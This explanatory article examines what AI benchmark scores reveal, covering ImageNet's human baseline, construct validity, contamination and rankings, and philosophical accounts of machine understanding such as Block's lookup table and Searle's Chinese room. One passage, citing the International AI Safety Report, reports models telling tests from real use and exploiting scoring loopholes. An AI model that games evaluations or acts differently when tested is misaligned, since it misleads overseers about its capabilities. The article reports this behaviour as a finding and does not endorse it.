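# Benchmark performance and understanding in AI systems

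## What a benchmark score is and what is inferred from it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items may be photographs to name, exam questions to answer or programs to write. Since the mid-2010s, AI systems have matched or outscored people on many benchmarks, and researchers and philosophers disagree about what those scores show. Some take a high score as good evidence that a system has the ability the test is named after, such as recognising objects or reasoning about mathematics. Others hold that a system can reach the right answers by methods quite unlike a person's, so the score alone is weak evidence that it has concepts or understands anything.

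The image benchmark ImageNet is a good first example because researchers have spent more than a decade closely examining its scores and the comparison with human performance drawn from them.

### Training a network and testing it

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers used part of it for a yearly contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. Entrants wrote programs that named the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that included "strawberry", "restaurant" and more than 100 breeds of dog.

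From 2013 nearly all the entries were neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights; the network that won in 2012 had 60 million. The pixel values of a photograph go in, and a score for each of the 1,000 categories comes out. Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are noise. A computer then works through photographs whose labels it has, one small batch at a time, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the right categories get low scores. For every weight it calculates how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and it shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

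new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss / ∂weight)

Here η is a small step size. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the Microsoft paper behind the first "better than human" claim, gives typical settings: batches of 128 photographs, an initial step size of 0.01, and about 80 passes through 1.2 million training images, which makes roughly 750,000 adjustments to the weights. Nothing in the procedure specifies which features of a photograph the network should use, so the weights will come to reflect the background if it helps predict the label.

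After training, the weights stay fixed and the network labels photographs it was not trained on. The contest had 100,000 of these, and the organisers kept their labels secret, so entrants had to send in their guesses for scoring. The test photographs came from the same places as the training ones, chiefly the photo site Flickr, and people had labelled them in the same way. This makes it an in-distribution test, which measures how well a network does on new items from the same source, collected by the same method, as its training data.

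Accuracy is the share of test items a system gets right, and error is the rest. ImageNet complicates this slightly, because each photograph has one official label while many show several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may contain an apple too. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted it correct if any of them matched. For N photographs, with dᵢⱼ equal to 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the label and 1 if it does not,

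top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

A top-5 error of 5% means that all five guesses were wrong for one photograph in twenty. This rule can be lenient. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the list has exactly five kinds of turtle, so a program that can recognize a turtle but not tell which kind it is can name all five and be marked correct.

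*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

### The human baseline of 2015

The figure for human performance came from two people. The first practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, using a screen that listed every category with 13 example pictures of each. That annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, lower than the 6.8% on the same photographs for GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014. The second practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%.

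In February 2015 the Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% and called it, to their knowledge, the first published case of a machine surpassing people on this challenge. The margin over the first annotator was 0.16 of a percentage point. The human figure came from a sample of 1,500 photographs, which gives it a standard error of about 0.6 of a point, so the network and that one person were effectively tied. The team cautioned that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Later reports repeated the claim without this caution. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* traces the claim into Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, which says machines passed the human baseline in image classification in 2015, and from there into a news report in *Nature*.

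The two error rates also don't show how different the mistakes were. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors by hand and attributed 37% of the first annotator's to fine distinctions, mostly between similar animals, and another 24% to the annotator not realising that a category was on the list. Fine distinctions made up only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors. The network also made two kinds of error that the annotator did not. Small or thin objects, such as a quill in somebody's hand, were involved in 21% of its errors, and sketches, statues, plush toys and the like in a further 6%.

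Shankar and colleagues later ran the comparison properly. Three of them reviewed about 40,000 photographs and recorded every correct label; 18.2% of the original ImageNet images they checked had more than one correct label. Five trained people then labelled 2,000 photographs, and any correct label counted. All five were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the networks of early 2015. Only the best networks of 2020 matched the best person, who still scored higher on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, with over 99% against 95%. The five labellers were the paper's own authors, and three of them had seen the test images during the review, although the top scorer on the original images was one of the two who had not. These figures bear on the claim made in 2015, but they don't measure the systems of 2026.

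A score also depends on which photographs are in the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11% to 14%. That drop is too small to support Karlsson's conclusion that the networks are good only at the particular images in ImageNet, since a network that had learnt nothing else would have lost far more. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of the drop to the new set's larger share of pictures with several valid labels. But Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for this by accepting any correct label, and the networks' accuracy still fell by 5 to 8 points, while each of the five people scored within one point on the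 two sets. About half of the original drop therefore seems to be real, and it appears after a change in the photographs that had little effect on people's scores.

Part of a network's benchmark score likely comes from patterns peculiar to the dataset. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that networks seem to owe some of their accuracy to features of ImageNet that people do not notice. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the existing photographs and found that the gains of networks that were recent at the time were substantially smaller than the original labels had suggested.

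### From a score to an ability

Few people care about ImageNet scores for their own sake. They care because a score seems to reveal an ability, and the reasoning that leads from one to the other has three steps:

1. The system scores high on task T.
2. People who score high on T do so through ability C.
3. So the system has C.

The headlines of 2015 relied on this inference, with naming photographs as T and recognising objects as C. People make the same inference about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems is taken to be able to reason mathematically.

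As it stands, the argument is not valid, because premise 2 is a generalisation about people and the system is not a person. The conclusion requires a stronger premise, that *anything* which scores high on T does so through C, and testing people cannot establish that. Premise 2 is believable because people's abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can tell a Bedlington terrier from other terriers can almost certainly also pick out a dog in a cartoon, and knows that dogs eat and sometimes bite. GoogLeNet, by contrast, made far fewer mistakes over breeds than the human annotator did but had trouble with sketches and toys.

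The two also learnt the task differently. The annotator needed 500 practice photographs, because a person can already recognise most of the objects and mainly has to learn the categories' names and where they are on the list. The network started from random weights and went through 1.2 million labelled pictures dozens of times. This difference removes the usual reason for assuming that the network has the ability, though it does not prove that the network lacks it.

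The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the best-known statement of the mistake of inferring broad ability from performance on one task. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) distinguishes performance, what a system does on a given task, from competence, the underlying ability. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks describes how people see another person perform one task and "guess at competence over a much bigger set of tasks". The guess is usually sound for people, but the error comes when somebody hears that an AI system has performed some task and applies the same rule of thumb to it. In a later post, Brooks adds that the resulting estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". His claim about how often this happens rests on long experience rather than a count, and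 much of that experience comes from a time when most AI systems did a single job. A present-day language model performs thousands of different tasks, so an observer has much more evidence of its competence. Brooks's logical point still holds, though, because the rule of thumb was calibrated on people.

A benchmark score can also understate competence. The second annotator on ImageNet had a 12% error rate, but 48.8% of those errors came from failing to spot the right category on the list. The error rate therefore doesn't show that this person had trouble seeing.

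A defender of the three-step argument can reasonably reply that T should be chosen well. If a test is so varied, and so hard to pass by any other means, that having C is the only practical way to get a high score, then the stronger premise is true of that test and the conclusion follows. Whether this holds has to be checked for each benchmark.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language-model benchmarks. They distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and scoring used to measure it. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark,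 the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring checks whether the answer matches exactly.

One can test such a link by checking several kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if its scores correlate only weakly with scores on tests of something else. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance.

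Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders do any of this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, found 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 experts review them using a fixed questionnaire. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their items from whatever dataset was readily available, and 27.0% took some of their items that way. Reusing convenient questions can limit what a score predicts. For example, questions from a school competition that bans calculators have numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a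 high score on them does not predict how a model handles large numbers.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The audit also stops in 2024, and it measures only what authors reported; a benchmark can be valid without anyone having shown it. Still, the papers that introduced nearly half of these benchmarks gave no support for inferring the ability from the score.

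The practical consequences of a weak link between a score and what is inferred from it are clearest in medicine. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collect 28 cases in which good test results were not matched by usefulness. One is a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system did well in its developer's internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures, so their list shows that such gaps occur in several fields but not how common they are.

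### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It makes even a well-designed test unreliable. The ImageNet contest guarded against it by keeping the test labels secret. Language models train on huge quantities of text from the web, where most benchmarks and discussions of their answers are freely available. Premise 2 has the same weakness when applied to people, since a high exam mark reflects knowledge of the subject only if the candidate has not seen the paper beforehand.

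Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure contamination in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results together with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions were flagged. A question's presence on the web does not prove that a model trained on that page, so they also gave six models 100 questions in both their original form and a reworded form that described key names indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the reworded ones. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points for two of the models and did not fall for GPT-4o.

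The direction is plausible, but the numbers should be treated with caution. With about a hundred questions, a single model's accuracy has a standard error of around five points. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This looks more like an error in reading its answers than a measure of its ability. The paper's average by subject gives a drop of 11.5 points, which differs from its other average of the same data, although the two should agree because the groups are nearly equal in size. GPT-4o, the only model that lost nothing, also wrote the rewordings. An indirect description can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. The paper's estimate that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores was calculated by multiplying accuracy by the contamination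 rate and a constant of 0.4, not measured directly.

A third experiment has a similar weakness. The models had to fill in a missing word from a question or a missing wrong answer from its list of options, and Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised based on the models' success. Their baseline for the missing word assumes a random draw from the whole vocabulary, but anyone who reads English can often guess the word from those around it. The study gives fair grounds for thinking that some MMLU scores are inflated, but does not show by how much.

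### What rankings can still do

Despite all this, benchmarks have plainly been useful. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the phrase "iron rule" to describe their role in the field, where a new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best existing score. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, considers them broken but fixable.

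In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt explains that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings do to a surprising degree. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely agrees with their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible otherwise. When they trained the main network designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main thing benchmarks offer science. Results on the rebuilt ImageNet test fit this view. Every network lost accuracy on it, but improvements on the old test still went with improvements on the new one.

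A ranking is more modest than a verdict on ability. An engineer can use one to see that design A beats design B even if no one has settled what the test measures. "Better than human" is also a ranking, but the human's place in it, unlike the models' places, changes when the test is rebuilt. In Shankar and colleagues' data, a network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 95.5% on the original photographs, ahead of two of the five people. On the rebuilt set it scored 89.6%, behind all five.

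Hardt argues that even the ranking of language models may be unreliable. Developers train them on different and largely unknown data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test, which evens out the preparation. Current benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one table, much as an election combines voters' preferences, and adding a few weak models to such a table can change the order at the top. As models become more capable than the people who would mark their answers, developers turn to other models as judges, which tend to favour their own output.

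The gap between tests and use has also become a concern for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the performance of leading systems "jagged". As of February 2026, these systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had difficulty counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The report adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in scoring. A system that behaves differently when tested can appear less capable than it is, so the report warns that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

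## What it would mean for a machine to understand

Checking whether a high score shows that a system understands medicine requires first saying what understanding medicine involves. Philosophers have mostly studied understanding in people, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) apply that work to AI in *Machine understanding*. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, such as a language, a disease or a person. They start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees.

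This section uses a doctor and one disease, iron-deficiency anaemia, as its example. The body needs iron to make haemoglobin, the substance in red blood cells that carries oxygen. When iron runs low, often because of slow bleeding, haemoglobin falls and the patient becomes pale, tired and breathless.

Someone who reads in a leaflet that a lack of iron causes anaemia knows a fact about the disease, but may not know how the lack of iron causes it. Recognising the disease is different again, because a laboratory assistant can learn to spot the small, pale red cells of iron deficiency under a microscope without knowing why a lack of iron produces them.

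Being conscious means having experiences, such as feeling tired. A patient can feel the effects of anaemia for years without understanding it, while a doctor who has never had it understands it well. Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness of some kind. Chen and colleagues give the example of learning that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The comparison seems to deepen understanding, but perhaps only for a being that can consciously imagine things. The case for requiring experience is stronger for things like grief than for anaemia.

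### Four accounts of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, group the main philosophical accounts of understanding by what each treats as central. For James Woodward and Michael Strevens, the central element is a grasp of what would happen if something changed. A doctor with this grasp of anaemia can work out that iron tablets will raise a patient's haemoglobin, and that it will fall again if an ulcer keeps bleeding. To understand in this sense, a machine would need to learn more than which things occur together. People who take iron tablets are more likely than others to be short of iron, since that is why they take them. A system that had learnt only this correlation could predict fairly well who is anaemic, but it would be wrong about what happens when a doctor prescribes the tablets.

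Alison Hills and Henk de Regt describe understanding as a cluster of abilities, a kind of control over the relation between a fact and the reasons for it. A doctor who understands why a patient is tired can explain it, follow a colleague's explanation, and adapt the reasoning to a patient whose gut does not absorb iron properly. On this account, a machine's inner workings matter only through what they enable it to do, which makes it the account most favourable to benchmarks. Still, a single benchmark tests at most some of these abilities. A person who has one of them usually has the others, but a machine may not, so a tester would have to check each one separately, using cases that are new to the machine.

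Another group, including Stephen Grimm, Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig, holds that to understand is to grasp connections within a body of information. The doctor's diagnosis fits with what she expects to see in the blood, with the likely causes and with the treatment. A machine's answers to related questions would have to fit together in the same way. If it diagnoses iron deficiency and then predicts unusually large red cells, it has missed a connection. But a set of beliefs can be well connected and false. The theory of the four humours linked symptoms, temperament, diet and treatment, and it led physicians to bleed their patients. Some philosophers say understanding doesn't have to be accurate, because scientists learn a lot from false simplifications such as frictionless planes. Others reply that these simplifications help only through what they get right.

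Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher describe understanding as unification, or bringing many cases under a few principles, and Daniel Wilkenfeld describes it as compression. Dozens of anaemias, for example, fall under one rule: haemoglobin runs short when the body makes too little of it, or loses or destroys red cells too fast. A doctor who knows the rule can begin to investigate an anaemia she has never seen. To understand in this sense, a machine would need to hold something much smaller than a list of cases, from which it could recover those cases and predict new ones. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) develops a version of this idea for neural networks. In this account, a pattern in data is real if a finite procedure describes the data more briefly than listing it would, and also supports predictions that are well above chance. A system understands to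 the degree that its internal model captures such patterns, so a system that only memorises has no understanding.

The accounts overlap a good deal in practice, and a high score can point the opposite way from all of them. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a list of measured distances and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes

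d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and gets 76%. A benchmark would rank LOOK-UP first. Yet EQUATION can handle any time at all, shows what would change if gravity were weaker, and fits every case into one line. A tester could expose the difference by asking about a time that is missing from LOOK-UP's list.

### Block's lookup table

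Suppose the list is complete. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses such a machine to object to the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, so his argument is also relevant to understanding.

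Programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps the remarks that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would make, and store them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge's next remark it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The argument is short:

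1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So this capacity is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies also matters.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. In Block's words, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly but need not be any good at chess. Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes the opposing intuition that if someone has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he was only faking his fluency. The chess case seems to me a fair answer to comparisons of this kind, since it shows that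 a flawless performance can come from somebody else's skill.

Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He says Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent, and his argument rules out only certain ways of producing replies.

The table would be enormous. With 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space, the number of different exchanges 1,000 characters long is

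27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

and 1,000 characters is about a minute of talk. Most of those strings are gibberish. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, so roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, of them would read like English. Block mentions a further saving. The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's half of the exchange multiplies, which brings the figure down to about 10¹⁵⁰. His own rough estimate for a full hour was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

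Shieber compares numbers of this kind with the storage capacity of the universe. If every region of space at the smallest scale physicists consider meaningful, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, held one bit, the accessible universe would hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, and notes that a better physical estimate is about 10¹²⁰. Even 10²⁰⁰ bits would be exhausted by conversations of about 670 characters of English, less than a minute of speech. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) lowers the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27, because a signal has to travel to the stored reply and back before the machine can answer. For a store one mile in radius with a realistic density of data, the limit is under 6 seconds.

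Judges see only a sample of a machine's possible conversations, so Shieber also has to justify inferring a general capacity from that sample. If a machine could handle at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would pass more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He attacks a view about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a view, even if nobody could build it. That seems right, but whether an actual machine understands is a question about physically possible machines. Shieber's result matters for that question because it shows that no language model can be holding its side of an open conversation by looking up complete exchanges. It doesn't rule out lookup on a benchmark,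 though. A fixed list of a few thousand questions needs a table with only a few thousand entries, and a contaminated model may have something close to one.

Ruling out a complete table of answers still leaves many other poor ways to produce good ones. Shieber says that he has defeated Block's argument but has not shown that passing the test proves intelligence. Any machine that fits in the universe must compress, but it may compress badly. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. An image classifier that relies on backgrounds has also compressed its training data, but the regularity it uses, though real, has little to do with the objects.

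Block's own example of a compact but unintelligent machine is less convincing. The machine would predict what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body, and this simulation would preserve everything about the person's reasoning that the four accounts require. Shieber reports that Block later said a closely related claim in the paper went too far.

### The Chinese room

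John Searle's objection applies to every program, however well it compresses. Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say so, because the program held general information about restaurants.

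Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, which he identifies only by shape. Unknown to him, the writing contains a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, with the rules as the program, but he does not understand a word of the Chinese. Searle argues that running the program cannot make a computer understand Chinese either, since the computer has nothing that he lacks. For a present-day language model, the rules would be its weights and the instructions for multiplying and adding them.

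According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle is assuming that if a person lacks an ability, every system within that person lacks it too. This is not generally true, since a person's immune system distinguishes between viruses that the person cannot tell apart. Searle is right, though, that good answers alone do not prove that the system understands, because the dispute is about whether such answers are proof. The thought experiment leaves the question open for anyone who doesn't already share his intuition.

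Defenders of the robot reply accept that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. They argue that if the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot's head. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, the symbols he sends out happen to move the arms, and he understands no more than before. He also points out that the reply concedes his main claim, that a program by itself is not sufficient. He is right, but someone can concede this and still hold that a program with the right connections would understand. His argument from his own ignorance inside the robot is also open to the same objection as his argument from his ignorance in the room.

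In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen also says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Chen, Grimm and colleagues discuss this requirement using the example of an ImageNet network that labels a picture "class 949". That label is linked to strawberries because people took photographs of strawberries and marked them as such. A language model is similarly linked to the world, though indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Critics doubt that this link is enough without perception or an intention to communicate.

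If Searle is right, no test score or discovery about a program's inner computation can be enough to show that it understands. Neither EQUATION nor LOOK-UP would understand anything, and the argument would not help a doctor choose between two diagnostic programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle later restated the conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something, and that the original argument does not directly support this change. It also notes that someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness.

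### Present positions

Queloz and Beckmann divide the current debate into three camps. One camp, which they call anthropomorphisers, applies words like "understand" to language models without apology. It includes Sébastien Bubeck's Microsoft team, which studied GPT-4, and the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who believes that today's models understand language as people do. Nguyen says that Hinton does not appear to define the term.

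Deflationists think the word "understand" should not be applied to language models. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Deflationists think that describing this process in terms made for minds adds nothing. Queloz and Beckmann count Noam Chomsky, Murray Shanahan, Luciano Floridi and Emily Bender among them. Bender and her co-authors gave the position its best-known phrase when they called language models "stochastic parrots".

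Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, also denies that current systems understand the world, but for a different reason. Nguyen reports that LeCun considers them less smart than a household cat and unable to plan or reason well. Better machines could overturn this claim. Nguyen also observes that models now solve research-level mathematics problems, which makes LeCun's claim about reasoning hard to defend as it stands.

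The third camp thinks the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann say that people practise this attitude more often than they defend it in print, and cite the philosopher Maya Krishnan and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, comes close to it in the *Gazette* article when he says that a model that helps find a cure for a rare disease is useful even if it does not know what disease is. Alan Turing had a similar aim in 1950, when he proposed his test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" Shieber quotes a good objection by the philosopher James Moor, who argues that if the original question is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the test is a suitable replacement for it.

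Some of this disagreement comes from people using different criteria. Nguyen distinguishes those who look for competent behaviour, those who look for the right internal organisation and those who require a connection to perception and action. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it understands. Freeborn takes a position between these camps, arguing that neural networks often do understand, but in a "fractured" way, with many pieces of competence that each work locally and few general principles to unite them. This would explain why the same system can do very well on one problem and fail on an easier one.

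### The argument from trust

Queloz and Beckmann argue that the question is not idle and that deflationists cannot avoid it either. They imagine a doctor with a puzzling patient, to whom an AI model has suggested an unexpected diagnosis. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The doctor has to decide how far to trust this particular answer.
2. A mathematical description of the model does not help her, because it is equally true of the model's good and bad answers.
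3. The model's past scores do not settle the matter, because a model can score 95% by relying on superficial cues, and this patient may be unlike the earlier ones.
4. So she has to ask what kind of process produced the answer: whether it responds to the causes of the disease, holds up in new cases, fits with the model's other answers and rests on a general rule.
5. These are the questions that the accounts of understanding put at the centre, so she is asking whether the model understands, whatever words she uses.

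In step 3, the doctor can't narrow the model's record to similar patients without knowing what is causing the illness, because which patients count as similar depends on the cause. But the cause is what she wants the model to tell her.

This is persuasive for unusual cases but much less so for routine ones. If the patient comes from the same population as the test cases, a record of 95% is a good reason to trust the model even if nobody knows how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered its mechanism. The doctor can also sometimes check the answer directly. If the model suggests iron deficiency, a cheap blood test will show whether that is right, and how the model arrived at it hardly matters. Chen and colleagues make the related point that performance may matter most for AI systems used as tools.

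Step 5 has a different weakness. A meteorologist wants to know whether a weather simulation responds to the real causes of storms and will remain accurate in untested conditions. These are nearly the same questions as the doctor's, yet few people would say that the simulation understands the weather. A deflationist can therefore ask all the doctor's questions about a language model and still decline to say that it understands. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the debate was always about these distinctions, so a deflationist who relies on them has conceded it. That reply works against someone who says that all pattern-matching is alike, but not against Searle or anyone else who means by "understanding" something that no simulation has.

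The argument does show that the question matters. In the hard cases, where people most want advice, it makes a practical difference whether an answer depends on how the disease works or on the wording of the notes.

Queloz and Beckmann then propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its answer comes from "sound circuitry". This means internal components that reflect the relevant structure of the subject, are correctly activated by the case, and control the output. They support this definition with evidence from inside models. By this definition, a model can understand one case and not the next, even within the same subject. A doctor at a bedside cannot inspect the circuitry, but they suggest rougher checks she could do. She can rearrange the notes or change a detail that should make no difference, and see whether the diagnosis stays the same. Then she can change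 a detail that should matter, such as the history of bleeding, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

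## Recognising an object and having a concept of it

People who can identify a dog usually know many other things about dogs, while an image classifier produces only the label. Whether correct identification shows that a system has a concept depends on what else having a concept requires.

### Percepts and concepts

In a 2017 essay, Sarah Constantin, a writer on science and technology, distinguished percepts from concepts, either of which can produce a correct name. A percept is a group of inputs that are similar by some measure. A concept represents a kind of thing and supports inferences about it, and it stays the same when the input format changes.

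Constantin's example begins with the sentence "All men are mortal". To use it, a system has to know what counts as a man. Suppose it has learnt to group the photographs that show men, using grey images of 64×64 pixels. If a better camera then takes pictures of 128×128 pixels, each picture consists of 16,384 numbers instead of 4,096, and the grouping learnt from the old pictures does not cover the new ones. But the men are the same, so the sentence should still apply to them.

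Pixel similarity is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same object, even with one camera. For example, a stick figure can be drawn with n black pixels on a white page, where black counts as 1 and white as 0. If the difference between two pictures is measured as the straight-line distance between their lists of pixel values, the squared distance from the figure to a blank page is n. If the figure is shifted sideways until none of its black pixels overlap the original, the squared distance between the two figures is 2n. By this measure, the stick figure is closer to a blank page than to its own shifted copy.

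The camera test is easy to pass if taken literally, because any image program can shrink the larger picture to the old size. The test becomes hard when it includes changes that nobody prepared for, such as replacing a photograph with a cartoon, an X-ray or the word "man".

Constantin used the distinction to argue that larger versions of the networks of 2017 would not reach human-level intelligence:

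1. General intelligence requires reasoning about kinds of things, as in "All men are mortal".
2. Such reasoning requires concepts, and percepts are not enough.
3. Nobody understands concepts well enough to write them down as an algorithm.
4. Networks are unlikely to come to represent objects by themselves if their designers don't know how it is done.
5. So general intelligence will need a new idea as well as bigger networks.

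The argument depends mostly on step 4. Constantin noted that networks worked well on images partly because their designers had built in knowledge of images, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. She also compared hoping to get concepts by accident to drug research, where screening more compounds had not reliably produced more drugs. She offered this as a doubt rather than a proof, and an obvious objection is that children acquire concepts although no parent knows the algorithm.

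Some evidence against step 4 existed at the time. Researchers had found that DCGAN, a network that generates pictures of faces, had an internal direction for glasses. They averaged its internal codes for faces with glasses, subtracted the average for faces without, and used the difference to add glasses to another face. Nobody had programmed glasses into the network. But glasses look much alike in photographs of faces, so a good percept would also explain the result.

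### Pigeons and breast cancer

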